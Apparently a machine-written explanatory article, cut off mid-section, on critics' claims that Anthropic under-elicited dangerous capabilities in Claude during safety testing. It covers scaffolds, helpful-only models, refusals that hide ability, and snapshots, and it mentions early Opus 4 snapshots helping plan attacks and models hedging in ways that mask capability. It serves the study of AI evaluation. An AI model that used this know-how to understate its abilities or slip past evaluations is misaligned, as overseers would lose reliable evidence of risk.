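# Outside criticism of how hard Anthropic tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in Claude

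## How Anthropic's capability tests work and what elicitation means

Before Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude family of AI models, releases a new model, it tests whether the model could help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance by coaching a novice through making a biological weapon, and whether it could do hours of engineering work alone. Anthropic publishes the results in a system card, the report that accompanies the model. For Claude 3 through Claude 4, Anthropic could release a model with its ordinary protections if the model scored low, while a high score meant stronger security, closer monitoring and possibly a delay.

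Several outside analysts have argued that some of the low scores proved little because Anthropic's testers had not tried hard enough to make the models succeed. This effort is called elicitation, and it means using prompting, tools, repeated attempts or extra training to get a model to show its full ability in a test.

### One model, two scores

In an invented example, a tester wants to know whether a model can write a program that reads a shop's sales file and totals the sales for each month. She describes the file in a chat window and runs the first program the model writes. It crashes because some dates in the file are in a different format, and she records a failure. A colleague gives the same model the same task, but he also provides the file itself, a command line for running code, and a second attempt if the first goes wrong. The first program handles the dates but miscounts the refunds.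 The second is correct, and he records a pass.

Both tests used the same model. Her result shows what it could do without tools or feedback, which is a poor guide to what a determined user would get from it. Her test is an example of under-elicitation, which means testing that leaves a model's score below what a capable user or attacker could reach. The software that gave the model its tools and let it act, see the result and act again is called a scaffold. With more time, the colleague could also have fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on similar tasks.

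In tests for dangerous abilities, a model may refuse a task that it is able to do, and a refusal gets the same score as an inability. For example, one of the sample tasks that Anthropic (2023) drew up for testing autonomy is to write a worm, a program that copies itself onto every poorly secured machine on a small network. A commercial Claude model may refuse because it has had harmlessness training, which teaches it to decline dangerous requests. Testers can avoid this problem by using a helpful-only model, a version that follows instructions and has never learned to refuse harmful ones. They also have to pick a snapshot, a saved version of the model from some point in its training, and an early snapshot may lack skills that later training adds.

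### Safeguards that depend on test results

Anthropic set out the link between tests and safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023. The policy concerns catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. ASL-2 covered the models of the day, which might produce some weapons-related information but too unreliably to be of practical use. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse beyond what search engines and textbooks already allow, or that showed early signs of operating on their own. For ASL-3 models, Anthropic promised security good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights (the numbers that make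 up a trained model), along with automated detection of misuse and long red-teaming by experts. It would pause if these protections were not ready. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), frameworks of this kind later served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* around capability thresholds, which are abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them. The table gives the position in the 2024 version.

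| Domain | Ability of concern | What follows if a model has it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Significantly helping people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them | ASL-3 security and ASL-3 deployment safeguards |
| AI research and development | Doing the whole job of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher, or dramatically speeding up AI progress | At least ASL-3 security, probably more |
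| Cyber operations | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | No fixed consequence; Anthropic keeps the risk under assessment |

Dangerous capabilities are hard to measure directly. Nobody can give a group of volunteers a model and a year's funding to see whether they build a weapon. So Anthropic has relied on rule-out evaluations, tests on which a low score is taken to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability. For example, to rule out that a model can replace a researcher, Anthropic considered it enough to show that the model cannot yet do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. A model that fails at these tasks presumably cannot do a researcher's job. The inference is sensible as long as the model fails because it lacks the ability, and not because of a flaw in the test.

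For weapons, the evidence is more mixed. Anthropic's May 2024 progress report, *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, describes question-and-answer sets, which are quick to run but may be weak evidence of real-world risk, and trials that compare people using the model with people using a search engine, which are slow and need large enough groups. Anthropic also had experts probe the models and read transcripts. It tested cyber operations in the same round but had set no formal threshold for them, so a worrying score did not automatically trigger anything.

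The same progress report introduced the term "Red Line Capabilities" for abilities that would make a model too dangerous to store or deploy under ASL-2. To get a warning before a model reaches the red line, testers also set a yellow line, a score that the model should reach first. The gap between the two is the safety buffer. In the first policy, Anthropic measured the buffer in effective compute, roughly the computing power needed to train an equally capable model without any improvement in training methods. It planned to test after every fourfold increase and aimed for a sixfold buffer.

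This arrangement depends heavily on good elicitation. Suppose a model scores just under the yellow line. By the next test it may have almost four times as much effective compute, which still leaves a margin of a factor of one and a half before the sixfold mark where the danger begins. Now suppose a weak set-up makes every model look as if it had half its true effective compute. A model that seemed to be just under the yellow line would really be at almost twice that level, and by the next test it could be at almost eight times. That test would show that the model had crossed the yellow line, but by then it could already be past the sixfold mark. Real abilities do not grow this neatly, and Anthropic conceded in 2024 that the science was too immature to say precisely how large a buffer it needed.

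### The standard of 2023

Claude 3 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out under the original policy, in which Anthropic said it was important to evaluate models with "close to our best capabilities elicitation techniques" to avoid underestimating what a malicious actor could get out of a stolen model. Anthropic also acknowledged that nobody can currently put a true upper limit on what a generative model can do. It was therefore promising a level of effort, judged against its own ability to make Claude perform well. It identified refusals as a source of false negatives and promised to make a proper effort to avoid them.

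The definition of an ASL-3 model also accounted for elicitation. A model qualified if it could show the dangerous capability immediately or after additional work costing less than 1% of its total training cost. That work included fine-tuning, scaffolding, tool use and prompt engineering, all to the best standard Anthropic knew of. Anthropic reasoned that refusals were probably irrelevant to whether a model belonged at ASL-3, because that budget would almost certainly be enough to remove the model's training to refuse.

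In a more detailed appendix on autonomy, Anthropic said that it should train the model in general computer use, including on tasks similar to the test tasks, and to be as helpful as possible so that it would not refuse. Each attempt at a task could cost up to about $1,000, roughly the price of eight hours of a human expert's time. One success in ten tries counted as a pass, and passing half of the tasks reached the warning threshold. A person was to read the transcripts and work out why the model had failed, in case the scaffold was at fault, for example when the model kept getting stuck in a loop.

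Anthropic described its five sample tasks as placeholders and expected to change them, so it would be harsh to hold the company to every figure. Still, the appendix is the best evidence of what it meant by "close to our best". If a model already on sale turned out to be under-elicited and able to pass the tests, Anthropic planned to stop deploying it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

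Eight months later, in its May 2024 report, Anthropic was less sure that it could say what full effort meant. It noted that prompt engineering, fine-tuning and specialized reinforcement learning can all raise a model's performance, so no tester can guarantee having brought out everything. There is also no clear line between trying extremely hard to elicit a dangerous ability and training the model to have it. If testers push far enough, the test measures the training they added. That is a real difficulty for anyone who wants maximum elicitation, but it is a much weaker defense for leaving out an easy step, such as letting the model run its code.

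### The elicitation clause of October 2024

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released under the new policy, which lists four things Anthropic had to show before it could keep a model at ASL-2. One of them is covered by a short clause on elicitation. Its general standard is that Anthropic must demonstrate that its researchers cannot get sufficiently useful results from the model on the relevant tasks, given enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers. The word "extrapolate" allows researchers to spend less than an attacker would, but they must do enough to support a conclusion about what the attacker would achieve.

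Anthropic assumes that attackers may jailbreak a model (trick it into ignoring its safety training) or steal its weights, so it commits to testing models "without safety mechanisms (such as harmlessness training) that could obscure these capabilities". In practice that means something like a helpful-only model. The clause is less firm about attacker resources. Anthropic "will also consider" the possible gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting if a realistic attacker would have access to them, but this wording doesn't require it to measure that gain. The clause ends with a minimum of basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and keeping refusals low.

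So if a critic finds that Anthropic tested only a version with its refusals intact, they can point to a fairly clear breach. Faulting a crude scaffold is harder, because the critic has to argue that a realistic attacker would have built a better one and that Anthropic failed to allow for it. Elsewhere in the same assessment, Anthropic asks whether a model could reach a threshold without surprising advances in "widely accessible" techniques, meaning those available to a moderately resourced group with no confidential information and no large custom infrastructure. This standard is lower than the best that Anthropic itself can do.

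In its log of revisions, the company wrote that it dropped specifics such as the 1% figure and the sixfold buffer because particular methods may become outdated as research advances, and that it now aimed to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries. This reasoning has some merit, since a test that draws out more than any plausible attacker could trigger expensive safeguards unnecessarily. But the change replaced numbers that outsiders could check with a judgment about attackers.

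Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough from each threshold, and if it could not, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. It also promised to check at test time that poor results came from the model's limits and not from the design of the test. Under rules like these, a weak test cannot count as neutral evidence, because permission to stay at ASL-2 depends on the result.

Claude 4 was released under a later revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). By then the policy had split the weapons threshold into CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 and the research threshold into AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5. The two-to-eight-hour software tasks remained the early checkpoint. Anthropic's log of the 2025 revisions lists no change to the elicitation clause.

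### What version 3 keeps

Anthropic removed the clause in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a full rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026. It replaced the clause with a more general promise to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, and into sharing the findings. Anthropic now publishes periodic Risk Reports that combine test results, safeguards and its overall judgment of the danger, and it has made some provision for outside review of them. It still treats the theft and modification of model weights as threats, but it no longer promises to test models without harmlessness training, and it sets no minimum amount of fine-tuning.

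The main reason Anthropic gave for the rewrite was that a developer that pauses alone may leave the field to less careful competitors. It also wrote that it could not specify in advance which evaluations would settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it now prefers to ask for a strong overall argument. Earlier in February 2026, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but acknowledged that ruling this out under the old method had become increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like.

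Four revisions followed, up to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8. They adjust the definitions of the research and weapons thresholds and the rules on reports, redactions and reviewers, but none restores the clause. Anthropic still uses ASL as a name for the protections it applies to existing models, but no longer defines future levels by lists of controls. A strong argument that a model lacks some ability would presumably still need good elicitation, but the policy no longer explains what that involves. The 2023 to 2025 texts therefore remain the standard for judging Anthropic's testing of Claude 3 through Claude 4.

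### The critics

Zach Stein-Perlman is the most persistent of those judges. He runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what AI companies do about safety, and AI Safety Claims Analysis, which examines the tests that companies cite when they call a model safe enough to release. He introduced the second site in 2025 as a beta and planned to extend it from capability tests to safeguards. He works mostly from what the companies publish. Besides Anthropic, he has faulted OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for their tests, and xAI for running none. Commenters on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who work on AI safety post, have raised other objections.

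Anthropic's own Alignment Stress Testing team, whose job includes finding fault with the company's evaluations, also submitted reflections on possible under-elicitation alongside the Claude 3 Opus results. Anthropic passed them to its board and summarized them in a report to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

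## The argument that weak elicitation undermines a safety finding

Put together, Stein-Perlman's posts and the discussions under them amount to roughly this argument about Claude:

1. A low score shows that a model cannot do something only if the testers tried as hard as a capable user, or a thief with the model's weights, would try.
2. Anthropic's testers did not try that hard.
3. The gap between Claude's scores and its real abilities is either large or of unknown size.
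4. So the scores do not establish that Claude was safe to release with ordinary protections.

The conclusion is only that Claude's low scores were poor evidence that it wasn't dangerous. Someone can accept this without thinking that Claude was dangerous.

Each premise needs different evidence. For the first, a critic has to show that effort can change the same model's score by enough to matter. The second requires evidence of what Anthropic's testers did and what they could have done instead. For the third, the critic has to measure the gap or give a reason to think that nobody can estimate it.

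### Meta's hacking tests

The clearest evidence that effort matters comes from another company's tests. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a project at Meta, tested whether language models could exploit flaws in small programs, most of which were generated at random so that models could not have memorized the answers. In the buffer overflow tests, a program sets aside a small block of memory for its input, and the model has to write an input that spills over and changes a neighboring number. A model got half marks for changing the number and full marks for changing it to the right value. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models needed further work before they became proficient at writing exploits.

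Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, objected that Meta's set-up was unrealistically hard. The model received the source code and had to reply with a single string, without writing out its reasoning, running code or trying again. They built a scaffold called Naptime, in which a model could reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and Naptime automatically checked whether it had worked. The table gives the average scores they measured on the buffer overflow tests.

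| Model | Meta's prompt, one try | Meta's prompt, ten tries | Naptime, one try | Naptime, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.96 |

Critics often cite this result as a rise from 5% to 100%, which compares Meta's single try with ten tries in Naptime. With one try each, GPT-4 Turbo still went from 0.02 to 0.71, so most of the gain came from the tools and the room to reason. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over twenty tries in Naptime also rose, from 0.26 to 0.72, when Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability.

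The gains were much smaller on a second group of tests, in which the model had to make a program crash. Glazunov and Brand added a tool that catches memory errors and removed an accidental easy solution. After that, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 over twenty tries with Meta's prompt and 0.55 in Naptime. On a single try, Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse in Naptime than without it.

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, cites the case to criticize Meta. He grants that the model had no dangerous cyber ability, but calls Meta's reasoning "totally wrong" because its tests could not have ruled out such an ability. He is right about the reasoning, but the model that reached 100% was OpenAI's, and Glazunov and Brand gave no results for Meta's Llama models. The case therefore discredits the test but doesn't show how much Meta had underrated Llama.

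Glazunov and Brand were also cautious about what the high scores meant. In these puzzles there is always a bug and the model always knows how to reach it, but much of real security research is finding where to look. They thought such tools had to improve substantially before they could make a difference to a researcher's daily work. But that October, Google Project Zero (2024) reported that Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine.

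In July 2024, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues published Meta's next round of tests, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*. They acknowledged the Naptime results but again used a bare prompt for the exploitation tests, leaving tools and scaffolding to future work. They also had Llama 3 attempt a simulated ransomware attack. Every exploit it tried in 85 runs failed, and they rated the risk of autonomous attacks as low. In the same passage, they conceded that a malicious user who put more work into prompts, fine-tuning or agent software might do better. Meta publishes Llama's weights, so any such user could download the model and try this.

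### What counts as trying hard enough

If testers have to match a capable attacker, someone has to say what that involves. In September 2024 Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, put together a list of good practices for AI developers. He said that none of it was new. His minimum for fine-tuning matches the wording of guidelines from METR (2024), an independent organization that tests AI models, which described its own recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". On elicitation he asks developers to do the following, and to publish the details or otherwise show that the work was good:

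- Fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and act on its own, and perhaps in the skills under test.
- Test a helpful-only model, with no filters acting on its answers.
- Use a scaffold, careful prompts and chain of thought, which means letting the model reason in writing before it answers. A developer that keeps its scaffold secret should show that it works, either by running the same model in the best public one or by reporting scores on a public test where others have set a baseline.
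- Provide tools, often a web browser and a way to run code.
- Allow many attempts where an attacker would have them, as in coding. Elsewhere, allow many attempts anyway or use a weaker method, such as picking the best or the most common of several answers.
- Read transcripts to see how often the model fails for trivial reasons, and fix those problems.
- As a bonus, train the model on similar tasks.

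The rest of the list is about the tests themselves and who gets to see them:

- Publish the results, along with the tasks and methods. Where publication would be dangerous, as with weapons tests, publish a small sample and offer more to other developers, governments and auditors.
- Run the tests on smaller models too, to forecast how scores will grow with training.
- Before release, offer at least an unfiltered helpful-only model to the British and American government AI safety institutes and to the evaluators METR and Apollo, and ideally let them train it further. Let them publish what they find, and take it into account.
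- Define a dangerous level of ability for each threat, translate it into a test score, and leave a safety buffer.
- Choose tasks that really measure the ability in question.
- Cover all the major risks, including autonomy, hacking, biological weapons, and scheming or awareness of being tested, and perhaps manipulation. Use tests of AI research ability as an early warning.
- Use good public tests, such as some of Google DeepMind's and the hacking sets InterCode-CTF and Cybench.

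Stein-Perlman also compared the developers' practices in a table and ranked them. He put Google DeepMind first, OpenAI second and Anthropic level with OpenAI or just behind it. He placed Meta far below them, partly for "very poor elicitation", and everyone else lower still. He endorsed the ranking only weakly. The top three had published similar reports, and he had not judged the quality of individual tests, which he thought might matter more than anything on his list.

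He later corrected two of his judgments on Anthropic. He had inferred that the company used chain of thought in its tests, but Anthropic then disclosed that some of the tests had lacked it. He had also accused the company of quietly treating its autonomy threshold as a mere yellow line, and withdrew the charge after deciding that the policy was ambiguous. These mistakes, one in Anthropic's favor and one against it, suggest that this work is hard to grade from published documents.

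Anthropic had moved into first place by July 2025, when AI Lab Watch (2025) gave it 44% for risk assessment, the category that covers such tests. OpenAI got 32%, DeepMind 29% and Meta 1%.

### Anthropic's shortfall and its size

There is good evidence that Anthropic fell short on particular tests, but little about its testing as a whole. Besides the missing chain of thought, Stein-Perlman points to research tasks on which Anthropic gave Claude only one attempt, and to RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks on which METR got more than twice Anthropic's score from the same Claude model. He describes his examples as cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic study. Under the same essay, a commenter wrote that Claude Sonnet 4 could find previously unknown security flaws, that disclosure was under way, and that anyone who couldn't get the model to do this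 lacked the skill. Nobody there confirmed the claim, and it doesn't by itself contradict any score that Anthropic published. But if an outsider did draw out an ability that Anthropic's testers had missed, that would be strong evidence for the critics.

Stein-Perlman thinks companies' reported scores are substantially and "sometimes massively" below what their models can do, whereas Anthropic said in 2024 that it believed its own gap was small. The claim that the size of the gap is unknown is easier to defend. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, lists the effect of fine-tuning, scaffolds and prompting on performance among the things researchers do not yet understand.

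In single-attempt tests, the Naptime scaffold added 0.69 to GPT-4 Turbo's score and 0.03 to GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain ability level before it can use several tools in sequence. So a developer could be badly wrong if it measured a scaffold's benefit on last year's model and assumed the same benefit for this year's.

Attackers may also have methods that did not exist during testing. A commenter on the 2024 list made this point about models with public weights. If testers evaluate a model without training it to reason at length, and outsiders later learn how to do that training, the old scores will greatly understate what people can build. The same would be true if someone stole a model's weights.

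Another commenter, writing under the 2025 essay, argued that under-elicitation matters less than it seems. Current tests do not require a model to remember things over a long period or to learn on the job, and he thought this explained much of the difference between high test scores and real usefulness. If he is right, weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, while easy tests make it look more capable. The final judgment could still be about right, but a developer could rely on it only if it knew the size of both errors. Stein-Perlman's main complaint in 2025 was about interpretation, which better elicitation would not fix. Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its weapons thresholds but had mostly not explained what the thresholds meant.

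### When a weak test is enough

Stein-Perlman accepts easier tests or weak elicitation for some models in place of the whole list, as long as the developer is running the full test properly by the time a model becomes dangerous. When a model is nowhere near an ability, an elaborate test takes a lot of resources and may reveal little, since the score will be close to zero. The developer can instead use an easier version that a model is sure to pass before it passes the real one. Once a model might be close to danger, the developer should have the real test ready or be prepared to pause.

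A large enough safety buffer can also make up for weak elicitation, he argues, but fine-tuning, chain of thought and basic tools can add so much capability that he thinks a developer basically has to use them whatever its buffer. Even going from decent to excellent elicitation can bring a large and unpredictable gain. He would also vary the standard with the threat, partly because a company can sometimes correct a mistake after release. It can restrict its service if customers misuse it, but it cannot take back stolen weights.

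It is unclear whether this exception covered Anthropic. The company measured its buffer in effective compute, and a jump from 0.02 to 0.71 on a hacking test doesn't convert into that unit in any obvious way. To rely on a sixfold buffer, Anthropic would have had to estimate how much computing power its missing tools and attempts were equivalent to. That estimate could be very rough if Claude was far from the thresholds, but would have to be much more accurate if Claude was close.

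### Where elicitation ends and training begins

If Anthropic accepted the critics' standard, its testers would try to match what a thief with Claude's weights could do. The thief can train the model further, so the testers should too, but it isn't obvious how far they should go. They might fine-tune it on general command-line exercises, then on hacking puzzles that resemble the test, or reward it thousands of times for solving the test puzzles themselves. At some point they would cross the blurred line, which Anthropic pointed to in May 2024, between drawing out an ability the model already has and teaching it a new one.

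Glazunov and Brand did not train GPT-4 Turbo, so all of its gain came from how they let it work. Prompts, tools and repeated attempts do not change a model's weights, and most of the specific failings that critics allege concern methods like these.

Training on similar tasks is a harder case, and the critics disagree about how much it matters. Stein-Perlman lists it as a bonus. A commenter under his post replied that it is a key part of adequate safety testing, since machine-learning researchers have long used it to find the most that a general model can do on a specific task. Anthropic had already agreed with the commenter's view in its 2023 appendix on autonomy, at least in what it aimed to do.

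One way around the problem is to ask what the extra training would cost an attacker, rather than whether the ability was in the model all along. Under Anthropic's original 1% budget, it made no difference whether the testers had uncovered a dangerous ability or added it. A skeptic could reply that an attacker might get the same result by spending the same money on a freely available model, in which case Claude would have added nothing to the danger. Testers could check this by giving both models the same training and comparing their scores.

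Anthropic wrote in May 2024 that it hoped to make more precise claims about sufficient elicitation in later versions of its policy. The version it published that October dropped the 1% budget and did not replace it with another figure.

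## Which versions of Claude were tested

Testers have to choose a version of Claude before they choose a prompt or tools. Anthropic saves snapshots throughout training and can also make versions that refuse less, such as helpful-only models. Critics have objected that it tested models with their refusals intact, and that it tested models other than the ones it released. Either problem can occur without the other, because a helpful-only snapshot may come from too early in training and the finished model may refuse.

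### How refusals lower a score

Anthropic measured this effect when it tested Claude 3. In one trial, people answered harmful biology questions using internet search alone, Claude 3 with its safeguards, or Claude 3 without them. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, people using the model without safeguards seemed slightly more accurate than those who only searched, and took less time. People using the model with safeguards did no better than those who only searched on either measure. If Anthropic had tested only the model with safeguards, it would have concluded that Claude 3 gave no help.

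An outright refusal is easy to find in a transcript, but hedging is harder to catch because a model that answers in generalities and skips the difficult step looks much like a model that doesn't know the step. Anthropic warned in its June 2024 *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* that its scores might be too low for this reason.

Safeguards can also hide progress from one model to the next. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of its hacking tests when both ran without safeguards. With safeguards, the two performed about equally. Someone who stole the weights of Opus 4.8 would still have benefited from the improvement.

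### Early and late snapshots

Developers keep training a model until shortly before release, so a low score from an early snapshot may be out of date by launch. But the last snapshot isn't always the best at everything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that some snapshots did better on weapons tests and others on hacking or autonomy, a pattern the company had also seen with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A tester who tries only one snapshot, early or late, can therefore miss the highest score in some field.

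Snapshots can also differ in what they are willing to do. Fortune (2025) reported that early versions of Opus 4 would help plan terrorist attacks if prompted. Anthropic said it had largely fixed this by restoring a dataset it had accidentally left out of training. In a capability test, the missing dataset would have done little harm and might even have helped, since a model that complies shows more of what it can do. But the early version would have been a poor guide to how the released model behaves.

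### Why a helpful-only model can be weaker

Stein-Perlman's list of good practices includes testing a helpful-only model, but this may not settle the matter, because the process of making such a model can damage it.

Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus using what the model card calls a "lower-refusal version", made by training refusals out of the existing model. In its May 2024 evaluations report, which Stein-Perlman quotes in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), Anthropic acknowledged that these methods were "suboptimal compared to training a 'helpful only' model from scratch". It said they could have damaged the model's capabilities or made them harder to elicit, and that further fine-tuning might produce a substantial jump in capabilities. Anthropic's evaluation teams still did not believe the model had crossed any of their warning lines, but they listed the limits of these methods among the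 reasons their tests could have missed a crossing.

Some of the scores look consistent with damage. Anthropic found that Opus did worse than the older and generally weaker Claude 2.1 on some experimental tests of biological design, and on two of four standard sets of biomedical questions. The company took both results as signs of under-elicitation. They don't show that removing the refusals caused the low scores, because poor prompts or noisy new tests could have had the same effect. But testers have good reason to suspect the set-up when a model does worse than its predecessor on biology and better on nearly everything else.

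The removal can also be incomplete. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a study of publicly available helpful-only models, found that they still failed to comply with some requests in StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful prompts. Some expressed regret after giving a harmful answer, and some went along with users' delusions. One model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, still refused some questions that the Chinese government considers sensitive. Other developers made these models, so the results are not direct evidence about Anthropic's, but they show that a model labeled "helpful-only" may not use its full capabilities on every dangerous task.

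Finally, a helpful-only model may be older than the released one. In a hypothetical example, a helpful-only snapshot from April solves 40% of a set of virology tasks. By June, further training has raised Claude's success rate to 60% when it doesn't refuse, but the version Anthropic plans to release refuses a third of the tasks, regardless of difficulty, so it also scores 40%. Both scores understate what someone who stole the June model could do after removing its refusals. To measure the 60% rate, Anthropic would need a good helpful-only version of the June model.

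### What Anthropic tested, model by model

The table lists the versions of Claude that Anthropic tested for dangerous capabilities. "Unconfirmed" marks a gap in the evidence and does not mean Anthropic kept the detail secret.

| Model | Versions tested | Was one helpful-only? | Safety level and the version it rested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) | A lower-refusal version, versions from earlier in training, and a refusal-trained one very close to release | No, only the lower-refusal version | ASL-2, on all rounds of testing together; Anthropic named no single version |
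| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | A refusal-trained version; Anthropic did not disclose whether it was the final one | No; Anthropic estimated how a helpful-only model would have scored | ASL-2, on the refusal-trained version and the estimate |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | ASL-2; version unconfirmed |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Several snapshots from different points in training | Probably | ASL-2; version unconfirmed |
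| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Several refusal-trained snapshots, several helpful-only snapshots and the final release candidate | Yes | ASL-3 as a precaution, on the release candidate and the trend during training |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | The same mix as for Opus 4 | Yes | ASL-2, on the release candidate and the trend during training |

The "probably" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet marks an inference. Anthropic described its Claude 4 testing, which included helpful-only snapshots, as similar to a process it introduced with 3.7.

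The objection about refusals is strongest for the June 2024 Sonnet. Anthropic tested a model with its harmlessness training in place, then used unspecified "internal research techniques" to get answers without refusals and so estimate what a helpful-only model would have scored. Without knowing the techniques, outsiders can't tell how good the estimate was. Anthropic had at least one helpful-only model by then. The addendum's charts of human ratings include a model labeled "Helpful-Only", which raters preferred to Claude 3 Opus in only 17% of comparisons on harmlessness. The charts don't identify which Claude model this was, and an older one would have been a poor substitute for the new Sonnet.

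In Anthropic's defense, its policy did not require a full round of tests for this release because the new Sonnet had not reached four times the effective compute of Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic presented the tests as voluntary. It did not firmly promise to test models without harmlessness training until four months later, in its October 2024 policy.

Anthropic dealt with refusals in Claude 3 Opus but, by its own account, did so badly. It tested only Opus, the largest of the three Claude 3 models, and gave the smaller Sonnet and Haiku the same ASL-2 rating based on the Opus results. That shortcut is reasonable if the larger model is at least as good at every dangerous task, but a model weakened by refusal removal gives a less reliable upper limit on the other two models' capabilities.

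The refusal objection was much weaker by Claude 4. Anthropic generally repeated every test on every snapshot, in both the standard mode and the mode that gives Claude longer to reason. It then collected the scores from all snapshots in a report for the executives and directors who oversee the decision. Picking the highest of several scores tends to overstate ability slightly, since some of the difference between snapshots is luck, but overstating is the safer error when a test is meant to rule out a dangerous capability.

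It is less clear how much the highest scores counted in the decision. Anthropic wrote that it based its determination on the capabilities of the release candidates and on the trend during training. If a helpful-only snapshot scored well above the refusal-trained release candidate, Anthropic could have treated the gap as evidence of the capabilities an attacker might recover, or given more weight to the version customers would use. The card does not make clear which it did. Readers were also at a disadvantage because most published results came from the final, deployed model, whose safety training could lower its scores.

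Anthropic's list of versions does not include the training stage of each helpful-only snapshot, so the problem in the invented April-and-June example could still arise. This mattered less for Opus 4 at the ASL-3 boundary, because Anthropic had already conceded that it could not rule out the need for stronger protections. It mattered more for Sonnet 4, because Anthropic kept that model at ASL-2.

### Testing the final model

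The simplest answer to the snapshot objection would be to run the full set of tests on the final model before every release. Neither the original policy nor the October 2024 version required this. The October 2024 version required a comprehensive assessment only after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. The original policy had set that period at three months. Anthropic could rely on an earlier model's results for a model that reached neither threshold.

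In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Stein-Perlman wrote that relying on tests from the last six months was fine for the time being. He argued that the standard should change as models come closer to being dangerous and progress speeds up. By then, he wrote, people should be uncomfortable if a company says only that it ran tests within the last six months and the results were outside the safety buffer. He argued that the company should test the final model before deployment.

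The June 2024 Sonnet supports his argument. It fell short of the fourfold trigger, yet Anthropic reported that it solved 64% of problems on an internal coding test, up from 38% for Claude 3 Opus. The test requires fixing bugs or adding features in real software projects, which is close to what Anthropic used to measure autonomy. If the company had relied on the Opus results, it would have missed a large gain in one of the abilities it was monitoring. Effective compute only roughly predicts how well a model will do on a particular task, and a few months of training aimed at coding can raise a coding score substantially.

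Anthropic has usually run some tests on such releases even when it didn't have to. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.1 met neither trigger compared with Opus 4, so its policy required no new tests, but it ran automated ones anyway. It did the same on a larger scale for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to that model's *System Card* (2025), and gave the model ASL-3 protections as a precaution. Automated tests are much better than nothing, but they leave out evidence that takes longer to gather, such as trials with human participants and long sessions with weapons experts, which may show dangers that a question set misses.

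Stein-Perlman concedes that testing the final model is expensive and delays its release, and that a company with a finished product has an incentive to rush. Anthropic gave a related reason for lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. A hurried test of the final model may elicit less than a careful test of a snapshot from a month earlier.

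Outside testers face the same choice between an early snapshot and a near-final version, but with less time. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a near-final version of the June 2024 Sonnet. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it had three working days with an early snapshot. An early snapshot lets outsiders start before the launch date is close, but three days is very little time to build a scaffold or fine-tune either version.

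As a compromise, a developer could run the slow tests on a late helpful-only snapshot and repeat the quick ones on the release candidate. If the quick scores jumped, the developer would redo the slow tests and accept the delay. This would probably catch a gain like the one from 38% to 64%, but it would be less reliable for an ability that shows up only in the slow tests.

### Nostalgebraist's worry about many snapshots

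After the Claude 4 release, the blogger nostalgebraist made a separate complaint about the testing of many snapshots. The complaint concerned alignment tests, which examine how a model behaves, for example whether it deceives people or hides its goals, whereas capability tests measure what it can do.

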